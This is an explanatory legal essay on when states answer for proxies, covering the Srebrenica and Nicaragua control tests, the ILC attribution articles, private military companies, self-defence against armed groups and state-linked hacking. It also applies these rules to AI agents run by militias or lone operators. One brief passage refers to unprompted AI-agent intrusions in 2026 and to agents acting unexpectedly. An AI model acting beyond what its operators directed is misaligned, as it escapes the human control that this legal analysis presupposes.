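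In July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. By the time of the judgment in February 2007, the Republic of Serbia was the only respondent. The court found that the killings were genocide, then considered in three steps whether the genocide was Serbia's act.

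The Court first considered formal status. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but this did not make them organs of Yugoslavia, because they were serving the Bosnian Serb authorities. The Court then found that the Bosnian Serbs had not been completely dependent on Yugoslavia. Its military and financial support had been very important, but the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real autonomy. Finally, the Court looked for instructions from Belgrade or effective control over the massacre itself and found neither. On the evidence before it, members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without orders from Belgrade.

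Bosnia had urged the judges to use overall control instead, but they refused. They reasoned that the Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility, so its views on that subject carried less weight than its findings on the crimes. The test might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but a foreign state can be involved enough to make a war international without being responsible for every act of the side it supports. The Court's main objection was that a state answers only for its own conduct, and it thought overall control stretched the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far. It also rejected the argument that the gravity of genocide called for an easier rule of attribution.

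The Court still held that Serbia had violated its separate duties to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible. But the choice of test affected compensation. Bosnia received none for the failure to prevent the killings, because it had not proved that Serbian action would have averted them.

### The arguments for each test

The three tests differ in what a victim has to prove and in how much of the group's conduct then becomes the state's.

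| Test | What the victim must prove | What becomes the state's act | Result in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | The group relies entirely on the state, which controls it in all fields | Everything the group does, as if it were an organ | Not met by the contras or the Bosnian Serb army |
| Effective control | The state directed or controlled the particular operation | Conduct that formed part of that operation | Not met for the contras' abuses or for Srebrenica |
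| Overall control | The state supports an organised armed group and helps coordinate or plan its activity | The group's acts in general | Met by Yugoslavia over the Bosnian Serb army |

Suppose a government arms a foreign militia and helps plan its offensive, during which one unit executes prisoners on its own initiative. Under the overall control test, the executions are the government's acts, but under the effective control test, the victims would need to show that the government controlled the operation the unit was taking part in.

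The best argument for effective control is that it ties a state's responsibility to decisions its own officials made. Attribution can expose the state to reparation claims and countermeasures, yet a sponsor may have wanted a rebel victory without wanting, or even foreseeing, a massacre. Even under this strict test, the sponsor is still responsible for unlawful support and for failing to prevent crimes it had a duty to prevent. In the case of Srebrenica, the disagreements between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders suggest that support and joint planning do not always give a sponsor command over what a group does.

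The best argument for overall control is that a state should not be able to avoid responsibility by leaving the details to others. Under the strict test, a government can pay for an army, help plan its campaign and benefit from its victories, and it is least likely to be held responsible if it avoids discussing individual operations. Any orders it does give are likely to be secret. Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in *Tadić*, defended the decision in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He argued that the tribunal had deliberately applied the law of state responsibility because humanitarian law had no test of its own, so it did not matter that the defendant was an individual. He also argued that court decisions and state practice supported overall control for organised groups, and criticised the International Court of Justice for not examining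 that practice.

Cassese's criticism has some force, since the Court explained its principle more fully than it documented the practice behind its test. But the principle is strong, and the Court's ruling carries more authority on state responsibility. Effective control is therefore the safer statement of the law on attribution. Overall control remains important for deciding whether an armed conflict is international.

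### The Articles on attribution, in order

The Articles on State Responsibility set out the grounds for attributing conduct to a state, and a victim needs to establish only one. Articles 6 and 10, which apply less often than the others, cover organs lent to another state and rebels who come to power.

Article 4 covers state organs, including regional officials. In 1999, the US state of Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national, and the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution until the case was decided. The governor of Arizona had the power to act, and under Article 4 the governor's conduct was that of the United States. A state is also responsible for a body that in fact acts as one of its organs, even if the state's own law denies that body official status.

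Article 5 applies to people and companies outside the state's structure that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Some railway companies, for example, have police powers. If a railway guard uses those powers to arrest a passenger, the arrest is an act of the state, but selling a ticket is not. The victim does not have to show that the government controlled the guard, who may have had complete discretion over whom to arrest. The law must specifically grant public authority, so a law that merely allows citizens to defend themselves does not make their conduct an act of the state.

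Article 7, the rule on organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders, applies equally to Article 5 bodies. The standard example is the *Caire* case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming the officers had acted outside their powers or against a superior's order, because they had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the army had given them.

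Article 8, the main provision on proxies, covers a person or group acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. The crews who mined Nicaragua's ports on CIA instructions are a clear example. On control, the Commission broadly followed *Nicaragua*: the state must have controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. The Commission distinguished *Tadić* as a case about individual criminal responsibility and the rules of humanitarian law.

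A company's conduct can also be attributed to a state under Article 8. State ownership alone is not enough, because international law generally treats a company as legally separate from its owners. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on this ground because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its stake to achieve a particular result.

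Article 9 attributes to a state the acts of private people who perform governmental functions when the authorities have collapsed or are absent, if the circumstances call for someone to perform them. After the Iranian revolution in 1979, members of the Revolutionary Guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport before they had a clear official status. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for their treatment of a departing American, Kenneth Yeager. It reasoned that even if the new government had not authorised the Guards, it must have known what they were doing and had not specifically objected.

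Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. On this basis, the militants guarding hostages in Tehran in December 1979 were acting for Iran, although they had acted privately when they seized the embassy. Expressing support for the conduct is not enough. A state can also adopt only some of a group's acts, in which case Article 11 makes it responsible only for those.

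### Private military companies

A private military company may guard a convoy, run a prison, maintain weapons or train soldiers. Its employees are not state organs merely because a government pays the company. Whether their acts count as the state's depends on the powers they have and on what the government told them to do.

Article 5 applies to a contractor that guards prisoners if the law gives its staff powers of detention and discipline. Their use of those powers is then attributable to the state. An ordinary contract to repair trucks would not have this effect. Article 8 may cover a contractor with no public powers if, for example, an army officer orders it to destroy a particular building. Without such an order, the victim would have to show that the state directed or controlled the operation, which may be difficult if the company made its own tactical decisions.

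In September 2008, seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Iraq and Afghanistan, finalised a text on how these rules apply to private military and security companies in armed conflict. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) initiated the text, which appears in the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009). The document is not binding and creates no new obligations. Its first part restates existing law, and its second recommends good practices.

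The Montreux Document provides that a contract with a company does not in itself make the hiring state responsible for the company's violations. It lists four situations in which the state is responsible. Two correspond to Articles 5 and 8, and the other two cover staff whom the state has incorporated into its regular armed forces and members of organised armed units under a command responsible to the state. Where responsibility depends on control, the document requires the "actual exercise of effective control". This wording matters because governments with very different interests accepted it about nineteen months after the Srebrenica judgment.

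The document is more useful on what states must do when a company's acts are not attributable to them. It divides duties among the state that hires the company, the state where it operates and the state where it is based. All three must do what is within their power to ensure that the company respects humanitarian law. The hiring state must ensure that the staff are suitably trained and know their obligations, and must act to suppress violations. It may not hand over tasks that humanitarian law reserves for state agents, such as serving as the responsible officer of a prisoner-of-war camp.

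Under the more detailed recommended practices, governments should examine a company's record before hiring it, set rules on the use of force and keep the power to remove individual employees. They may also require a financial bond, much as the United States did with privateers in 1812. Officials and company managers can be criminally liable if they fail to control staff under their effective authority, although a contract alone does not create that liability.

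These good practices would probably prevent more abuses than a finer definition of control would, but governments have no legal duty to follow any of them.

### When a soldier or a proxy disobeys

Article 7 makes a state responsible for a soldier's acts even when the soldier disobeys orders, but it does not apply to proxies under Article 8. A soldier still holds an office while ignoring an order, whereas a proxy is connected to the state only by the state's instructions, direction or control. If the proxy does something else entirely, that connection may no longer exist.

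In 1898, Spain's government gave a practical reason for the rule on officials, observing that without it, victims would usually have no way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The rule does not cover what an official does as a private person. In the *Mallén* case, an American deputy constable attacked a Mexican consul twice. A claims commission treated the first assault as a private act but attributed the second to the United States because the constable had then acted in his official capacity, even though he abused it.

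When a proxy commits an unauthorised act, the Commission considers whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions to someone outside its structure generally does not take on the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully.

Suppose a state's intelligence service pays a local man to photograph a foreign warehouse. He breaks a lock to get in, takes the photographs and then sets the building on fire over a grudge against the owner. Breaking the lock was probably incidental to the job, so the state may be responsible for it, but the fire clearly went beyond the job. If an intelligence officer on the same assignment had started the fire to destroy evidence, it would be the state's act even if headquarters had forbidden it.

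According to the Commission, if people act under a state's effective control, their conduct is attributable to the state even when they ignore particular instructions, but conduct that escaped the state's control is not. These statements are compatible, although the difference between ignoring an instruction and escaping control may be very small, for a hired fighter and perhaps also for a machine. A court would need to know who was supervising the operation, what they could see and whether they could have stopped it.

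The judges in *Tadić* avoided much of this difficulty for organised groups by comparing them to state organs. They would have held the controlling state responsible even for acts that its instructions forbade. The International Court of Justice later rejected their test for attribution, so victims cannot safely rely on it.

The same distinction affects contractors. If a company guard with legal power to detain people beats a detainee against orders, Articles 5 and 7 make the beating the state's act. But if the state has only instructed a guard to escort a convoy and the guard loots a shop along the way, the looting probably falls outside Article 8. A government can therefore reduce its responsibility for contractors' acts by hiring them without giving them public powers, although it keeps its duties to supervise them.

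## Armed groups, militias and self-defence, 1837–2026

A state attacked by a militia may want to strike back even when no state controlled the militia. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but governments disagree about whether a private group can commit one. They disagree most when the group operates from a country that has not attacked anyone.

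### The *Caroline* and the text of the Charter

In November 1837, William Lyon Mackenzie led a failed rebellion in the British colony of Upper Canada. He regrouped with his supporters on Navy Island in the Niagara River and chartered an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to bring supplies. On 29 December, according to Brock University Library's *The Caroline Affair*, Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy led Upper Canadian militia to Fort Schlosser, on the American side, where the ship was moored. The raiders killed an American, towed the ship into midstream, set her on fire and let her drift. According to the encyclopedia entry *Caroline Affair*, President Martin Van Buren protested to the British government, which ignored him. The two governments did not settle the matter until 1842.

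In correspondence with the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence so immediate and overwhelming that it left no other choice and no time to deliberate. Ashburton accepted that standard, maintained that the raid had met it, and regretted that nobody had apologised at the time.

Lawyers still cite the exchange because both sides discussed self-defence against private people without suggesting that the US government had sent the ship. However, it has a serious weakness as a precedent because international law had no general ban on force in 1837, so Webster and Ashburton were not interpreting an exception to one.

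Article 2(4) of the UN Charter banned force between states in 1945. Article 51, which permits self-defence, requires the victim of an armed attack to be a UN member but does not specify the attacker. Governments that want to use force against armed groups rely on this omission. Their opponents read the two articles together and conclude that the exception, like the ban, covers only force between states.

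### How serious an attack must be

The United States defended its support for the contras partly by arguing that it was protecting El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica from Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels in El Salvador and raiding the other two. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands into another country and the "scale and effects" of their operation would make it an armed attack if regular troops had carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" would not qualify.

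The Court held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack either, although it could be an unlawful use of force or intervention. The victim of such lesser wrongs could take proportionate countermeasures, but a third state could not respond with force on its behalf. Judge Robert Jennings dissented on the supply of arms, which he thought could form part of an armed attack if the supplying state was also involved in other ways.

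The Court also compared the American claim of self-defence with the governments' conduct. El Salvador did not declare itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, nearly three years after the American operations began. The United States never reported its measures to the Security Council, although Article 51 requires states acting in self-defence to do so. The measures also started months after El Salvador had repelled the rebels' main offensive, so they were not necessary.

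In *Nicaragua*, the Court therefore set a threshold for groups that a state sends, but did not decide whether a group acting alone could reach it. The threshold is also imprecise. In a 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could meet it.

The same measure is now common for cyber operations. Many states would treat an operation as a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an occasional paper from the Australian Army's research centre. Deaths, injuries or physical destruction would probably suffice, but the number of AI agents would not matter in itself. A militia that used agents to wreck the turbines of several power stations would come much closer to an armed attack than one that used them to copy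 the operators' emails.

### After 11 September 2001

The day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council adopted resolution 1368, which recognised the right of self-defence, and resolution 1373 reaffirmed that right later that month. Neither resolution named a state as the attacker. Many governments took the resolutions as acceptance that a terrorist group could commit an armed attack. The precedent is ambiguous, however, because the United States told the Council that the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, had made the attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use the country as a base.

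Israel cited both resolutions to justify the barrier it was building in the occupied West Bank. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 9 July 2004* described Article 51 as recognising self-defence against an armed attack "by one State against another State". Israel had not claimed that any foreign state was responsible for the attacks. The Court added that the threat came from territory under Israel's own control, unlike the situation the Council had faced in 2001. It concluded that Article 51 was irrelevant to the case.

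That passage is the best judicial support for the restrictive reading, but the Court gave almost no reasons for it. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states. The Court's second ground, about who controlled the territory, would have been enough on its own to reject Israel's argument.

The ICJ had a better opportunity to settle the question a year later, in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and argued that between September 1998 and July 1999 they were defending Uganda against a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces. The Court found no satisfactory proof of Congolese involvement in the rebels' attacks. Even taken together, the attacks were not attributable to the DRC, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against it.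 The Court then said it had no need to decide whether a state may defend itself against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces".

Uganda's case was weak on other grounds. Its high command had listed five objectives for the operation, and only one concerned something that had already happened. Uganda had not reported to the Security Council in August or early September 1998. It had also captured airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from its border, which the Court thought out of proportion to a series of cross-border raids.

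The high command's order also complained that successive Congolese governments had not controlled all their territory, which is close to the argument that later became central to this debate. Judge Pieter Kooijmans thought it unreasonable to deny a victim self-defence merely because no state had attacked it, and Judge Bruno Simma agreed. The majority did not decide the point, so neither side can cite the judgment as support.

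### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that suffers an armed attack by a group may use force against the group in another state's territory, without the host state's consent, if the host will not or cannot stop the group. In *Unwilling or Unable*, Deeks describes the test as a traditional requirement of international law, but notes that states and scholars had said almost nothing about what it demands. It is unclear, for example, how long the host has to act or how much evidence the victim state needs.

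In February 2021, Mexico convened an informal meeting of the Security Council where states could set out their views in the abstract. The table follows the classification in Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021).

| View on force without the host's consent | States |
|---|---|
| Never lawful | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Lawful only where state authority has completely disappeared | Austria |
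| Lawful in a broad range of cases | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Unclear | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St Vincent and the Grenadines |

The supporters set different thresholds for self-defence. Australia, Estonia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom require an actual or imminent armed attack, and the Netherlands adds that isolated incidents are not enough. The United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. It also holds that once a group has attacked, a state does not need a new imminent threat for each later strike on that group while hostilities continue. The day after the meeting, the United States bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias. In its report to the Security Council, it relied on the militias' use of Syrian territory but did not suggest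 that any of their attacks had come from there.

Several of the unclear statements are also narrower than they look. India appeared to require that the host state actively support the attack. Russia accepted that terrorists can commit an armed attack, but said a victim state must seek the host government's consent if that government is doing all it can to fight them.

Mexico's Permanent Mission to the United Nations later set out the country's objections in *Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51* (2025). It counted at least thirteen states that had reported military action since 2014 on grounds Mexico considers beyond Article 51, and cited letters from the United States, Germany, Canada, Australia and Turkey as examples of support for the doctrine. It argued that other governments' silence is not consent, because many never learn of these reports and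 the Council does not discuss all of them. The Council left ten undiscussed in 2020 and seven in 2021. Since 2022, Mexico has tried to put the subject on the agenda of a UN committee that works by consensus, but it says that a minority of states, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have blocked it.

Supporters argue that the state under attack would otherwise have to wait for a government that cannot or will not help. Objectors reply that the host's territory is bombed, although it has attacked nobody, because of another government's judgement about its efforts. Some lawyers try to reconcile the two positions by treating self-defence against the group as an excuse for the incidental violation of the host's sovereignty. This leaves the hardest question unanswered, because it does not justify the host's loss of protection.

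State practice supports the objectors' case better for now. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, find that the doctrine's mainly Western proponents have not won consistent and widespread support. Stahn, in *Save in the Common Interest*, accepts that the wording of Article 51 allows self-defence against groups but treats the doctrine as contested. These positions are compatible because a group may be able to commit an armed attack without every strike on its hosts' territory being lawful.

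Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Doha on 9 September 2025 shows how broadly the "unwilling or unable" test can be read. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, find it difficult to call Qatar unable, since its government functioned normally. Calling it unwilling would mean counting its hosting of the officials against it, even though it was mediating between Hamas and Israel at the time. They warn that states may stop offering to mediate if doing so exposes them to attack.

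AI agents would make the host state harder to identify. A militia could sit in one country and run its agents on rented servers in another, whose government knew nothing about them. If that government would close the accounts when asked, it is neither unwilling nor unable to act, and bombing the data centre would not be necessary. Even supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would have little basis for a strike until the victim state had contacted the government, unless the danger left no time for that.

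### When fighting a militia becomes an armed conflict

Whether a state may use force is a separate question from how it must fight. The law of war binds both sides once an armed conflict exists, regardless of who started it.

Between states, the usual view is that any resort to armed force is enough. Fighting between a state and a group has to meet a higher threshold. In a 1995 ruling in the *Tadić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal required "protracted armed violence" involving organised armed groups. Later judgments examined two things:

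- intensity, including the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of people who fled;
- organisation, including a command structure, discipline, supplies of weapons and recruits, and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire.

Judges weigh these indicators together, and none is essential. Until the violence crosses the threshold, a government must rely on policing and respect the ordinary limits on lethal force; after that, it may target enemy fighters under the law of war. If a government fights the militia in another state without that state's consent, the ICRC considers the two states to be in an international armed conflict also, though some lawyers disagree.

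A militia that sends AI-guided drones against army barracks every week for three months would probably satisfy the intensity requirement. It makes no difference whether a pilot or software steers the final approach. Cyber agents on their own are less likely to meet that requirement. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that network intrusions, data theft and even large-scale deletion of data would not be enough. But if the militia is already fighting a war, the law of war also covers cyber operations it carries out as part of that war.

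### Militia members and civilians who take part

Combatants may lawfully take part in an international armed conflict. The enemy may attack them at almost any time, but if it captures them it must treat them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Besides belonging to a state that is party to the conflict, a militia outside the regular army must meet four conditions in Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention. It must:

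- have a commander responsible for subordinates;
- wear a fixed sign that others can recognise at a distance;
- carry arms openly;
- follow the laws of war.

Someone in ordinary clothes who runs cyber agents from a flat would struggle to meet the second and third conditions. A militia that habitually sends drones into residential districts fails the fourth. Additional Protocol I of 1977 relaxes the rules on visibility for states that have joined it, but the United States has not joined.

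In a civil war, or any other conflict between a state and an independent group, the group's members do not have combatant status. The government may prosecute them simply for taking up arms, although it must treat them humanely and give them a fair trial.

Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this rule has three requirements. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy among protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against another. The guidance is not binding, but it gives a workable starting point for a militia that uses AI:

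| Person | Likely position during an armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Militia member who regularly launches AI-guided drones | May be attacked even between launches |
| Villager who launches one drone for the militia | May be attacked while preparing and carrying out the launch |
| Volunteer who adapts targeting software for a planned raid | Probably taking a direct part |
| Engineer at a company that sells a general-purpose AI model | Protected civilian |
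| Militia fundraiser who never fights | Protected on the ICRC's view; the United States defines membership more broadly |

The words "for such time" are difficult to apply to autonomous systems. For remote attacks, the ICRC guidance limits participation to the attack and preparations integral to it. A hacker might launch a group of agents on Monday that disable military radars until Thursday. If the hacker monitors the agents and can redirect them, participation probably continues throughout. If the hacker can no longer affect the result, it is harder to say that the hacker is still taking part on Wednesday, even though the damage continues. Attacking the hacker then could be unlawful and would not stop the agents.

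AI agents have no status as combatants or civilians. The Australian paper describes autonomous cyber capabilities as tools that people use, not separate entities under the law. It says people exercise control in advance, by setting a goal before they activate the system. That description of control fits a militia's planned attack better than the unprompted intrusions of 2026, but an agent does not become a fighter by acting unexpectedly.

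For targeting purposes, a drone or server is an object. The enemy may attack it if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If the server also supports a hospital, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to patients against that advantage. A person who launched a drone is protected after surrendering, but the rule on surrender does not cover the drone itself.

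### One person with many agents

AI agents could let one person do work that once required an organised group. For example, a person with no accomplices might direct 2,000 agents. Some would select targets, others would buy parts and pilot drones, and a supervising agent would check their work. Over two months, the drones might destroy fuel depots and kill dozens of soldiers.

On paper, this operation has much of what judges look for, including a hierarchy, a supply system and a capacity for sustained, coordinated attacks. Its owner could announce a ceasefire and enforce it more reliably than many militia commanders. If the organisation requirement exists only to separate sustained military campaigns from riots and banditry, the operation arguably meets it.

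The better view is that AI agents do not count as members of an armed group. An armed group is made up of people, and the requirement that it be organised also serves to identify a party that can apply the law of war within its ranks. A commander can order fighters to spare prisoners and can punish those who disobey. Software has no duties under that law, so reconfiguring it is not discipline. The Geneva Convention's reference to a commander responsible for subordinates rests on the same assumption. Counting agents as members would also allow a government to claim wartime powers against a lone criminal who owned enough computers.

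Article 51 does not require an attacker to be an organised group, so states that accept self-defence against private attackers could regard the campaign as an armed attack. But the government would not be in an armed conflict with the person behind it, because an armed conflict with a private party requires an organised group. Unless the attacks formed part of another war, the government would have to treat the person as a criminal suspect and could use lethal force only if strictly necessary to protect life. It could still shoot down the drones and shut off the servers on its own territory.

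Five people who divide up the work, follow a leader and share weapons might form a small armed group, and their agents could then supply much of the intensity of violence that an armed conflict requires. Strangers who run the same software against the same enemy without coordinating would not form such a group. The *Tallinn Manual* makes a similar distinction for hackers who act in parallel, and it should also apply to people with agents. Investigators would need to show that the people themselves were cooperating, since coordination among their agents could be a feature of the software.

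## Hackers working for states and the rules for cyber operations, 2007–2026

Most state-linked hacking stays well below the level of an armed attack, so its victims rarely have a claim to self-defence. They usually want to know whether another government is responsible. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) describes how criminal groups, activists and private companies have attacked Ukraine and its allies, some with varying degrees of Russian direction and sponsorship and others entirely independently, for money or out of political sympathy.

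### Estonia, 2007

On 26 April 2007, riots broke out in Tallinn over the Estonian government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the city centre. Late the next day, attackers began flooding government and news websites with traffic. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, divides the campaign into two phases. For the first three days, the attackers were mostly people following simple instructions posted on Russian-language forums. From 30 April to 18 May, the attackers also used large botnets, networks of hijacked computers under common command. On 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War, the attacks shut down up to 58 sites at once. Estonia's largest bank lost its online service for about an hour and a half that day and two hours the next.

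The 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia involved computers in 178 countries. Some of the internet addresses belonged to Russian state institutions, but attackers can fake an address or hijack the computer behind it. On 1 May the foreign minister, Urmas Paet, nevertheless said that attacks had come from computers and people in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration. The next day the prime minister, Andrus Ansip, spoke of a "flagrant intervention with the internal affairs of Estonia". Both statements appear in NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*. Russia denied any involvement.

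By September the Estonian government had softened its accusation. Alas (2007, *Prank or terrorism?*) reported that the defence minister admitted there was "no solid evidence" of Russian government involvement and called the attacks "if not government sponsored, then government tolerated". Toleration is a much weaker accusation in law, because it does not make private hackers' conduct the state's own. At most, it could support a claim that Russia had failed in a duty to stop them.

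Activists from Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, claimed to have taken part in the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, and in 2009 a Russian member of parliament said that his assistant had carried them out. CCDCOE notes that the methods they described matched only some of what Estonia had experienced. Even if the claims were true, Estonia would have had to prove that Russian officials instructed, directed or controlled these people to hold Russia responsible for their actions.

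Estonia handled the attacks as crimes, and nobody seriously considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. Police could generally collect communications data only for offences that carried at least three years in prison, and Estonian law punished computer crimes with no more than one. Russia did not help the investigators, and its embassy said that Estonia had not formulated its request properly, according to The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks lead to war of words* (2007). By August 2009, only one person had been convicted, a 20-year-old man from Tallinn. A court fined him 17,500 kroons ($1,635) for disrupting the website of the main governing party, The Moscow Times' *Estonia Fines Man Convicted of Cyber Attack* reported.

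### NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware infected computers across Ukraine and then spread to the United States and elsewhere, causing billions of dollars in damage. The British and American governments blamed Russia on 15 February 2018. According to Britain's statement, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), the country's cyber security agency assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The government relied on this technical assessment and "the broader context" to conclude that the Kremlin was responsible. The White House promised "international consequences", according to RFE/RL. Russia denied the allegations.

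NotPetya is an easier case than Estonia for legal attribution. In 2020, US prosecutors accused six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, of deploying destructive malware worldwide, including in the NotPetya operation. They described the hacking group Sandworm as part of the GRU. If they are right, Sandworm is a state organ, and its attacks are Russia's acts even if no one can prove that Russia instructed or controlled them.

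Even so, Chatham House finds that no state making a public accusation over a cyber operation has explicitly alleged a violation of international law. Ansip's reference to intervention in 2007 came close, but his government soon backed away from the factual claims behind it. Chatham House gives several reasons for this reluctance: states disagree about what the rules require, some prefer the ambiguity because they run cyber operations themselves, and others fear retaliation or lack strong enough evidence.

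### An outside supplier to the GRU

In *United States v. Stigal*, US prosecutors accuse Stigal, a Russian national outside the government, of conspiring to hack into and destroy computer systems and data. They say he set up online infrastructure for officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who used it in attacks that included deploying the WhisperGate malware. According to Chatham House, the targets before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine included Ukrainian government systems with no military role. Stigal remains at large.

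Stigal's status makes little difference to Russia's responsibility if GRU officers carried out the attacks, because their conduct is attributable to Russia anyway. His status would matter much more if an outside supplier had chosen the targets and run the operation alone. The prosecutors do not have to prove that Russia is responsible under international law. Germany's published position, reproduced by the Cyber Law Toolkit, is that national courts' findings may help establish state responsibility, but that the legal criteria are not necessarily the same.

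The United States brought a second prosecution in December 2025, charging Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national, over attacks by two pro-Russian groups. Prosecutors say that the GRU founded and funded one of them, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, which allegedly damaged the control systems of public drinking water supplies in several US states. Control is harder to establish here because founding and funding a group would not satisfy the effective control test. To attribute the attacks to Russia under that test, the United States would need evidence of the GRU's role in the attack on each water system.

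The table shows how far technical, political and legal attribution went in the three main cases.

| Case | Technical findings | Public accusation | Legal claim against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Computers in 178 countries, some with Russian state addresses | Ministers blamed Russia, then said they could not prove it | None |
| NotPetya | British agency "almost certain" that the Russian military was responsible | Britain and the United States blamed the Russian state | None, but US charges against six officers |
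| Stigal | Online infrastructure allegedly set up for the GRU | US prosecutors linked the attacks to the GRU | None, but US charges against Stigal |

Chatham House knows of no case in which states have taken a dispute over a cyber operation to an international court. The UN Security Council has never adopted a resolution specifically on malicious cyber operations. In 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea sanctions that described the activities of the Lazarus Group, a hacking group sponsored by the North Korean state.

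### How the Tallinn Manual treats hackers

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the ordinary rules of attribution to cyber operations. The manual is not a treaty, so its rules bind states only where they correctly describe existing law. CCDCOE stressed that independent experts "acting solely in their personal capacity" wrote the first edition, according to Defence IQ's *Estonia drops 2007 cyber attack investigation, focuses on future defences*.

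Rule 15 of the Manual covers state organs and private bodies with governmental authority. A military cyber unit is an organ, so the state is responsible even if one of the unit's officers uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid without permission from superiors. The state is not responsible if the officer breaks into a network purely for private gain. A private security company can fall under the same rule if national law empowers it to defend government networks.

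Rule 17 covers other non-state actors. In one of the Manual's examples, retold by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a product widely used abroad. If the state oversees production and makes sure the product reaches its intended targets, it effectively controls the operation. A state may also adopt a private operation as its own, perhaps by using its cyber capabilities to shield the operation from attempts to stop it. A state's political sympathy, shelter, money and tools are not enough to attribute a private operation to it.

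Most of the argument over Article 8, the main provision on proxies, has been about control. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, argues that "instructions", "direction" and "control" are three separate tests. An instruction can be a fairly general order or request. Direction implies a continuing relationship in which the state leads without ordering every step.

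Mačák's reading, which separates direction from control, could help the victim of a hacking group that an intelligence service has guided for years, because the victim might prove direction without showing control over each intrusion. But it has less authority than the established test of control. James Crawford, who led the later stages of the International Law Commission's work on the Articles, treated direction and control as a single standard.

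Some lawyers want a looser test for cyber operations. Courts developed the existing tests for proxies that needed weapons from a state, whereas hackers can cheaply buy what they need. The strict test may therefore miss states that benefit from hackers without equipping them. But a group that needs nothing from a government is also more likely to make its own decisions. Overall control, the usual alternative, would not solve the problem, because it applies only to organised groups and many hacker collectives are too loosely connected to qualify.

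Chatham House considers a revision of the Articles unlikely, partly because some governments benefit from the difficulty of attribution. It prefers to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers, an approach that depends on a separate duty to prevent harm.

### Binding law and voluntary norms

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The group also stated in its report that "States must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" through information and communications technologies, and that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts.

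The norms are voluntary, but the statement on proxies partly repeats binding law. A government that instructs hackers to violate another state's sovereignty is already responsible for what they do. The statement is less useful against hackers whom a government merely encourages, because it covers "internationally wrongful acts", and a private group's attack is usually not one unless it is attributable to a state.

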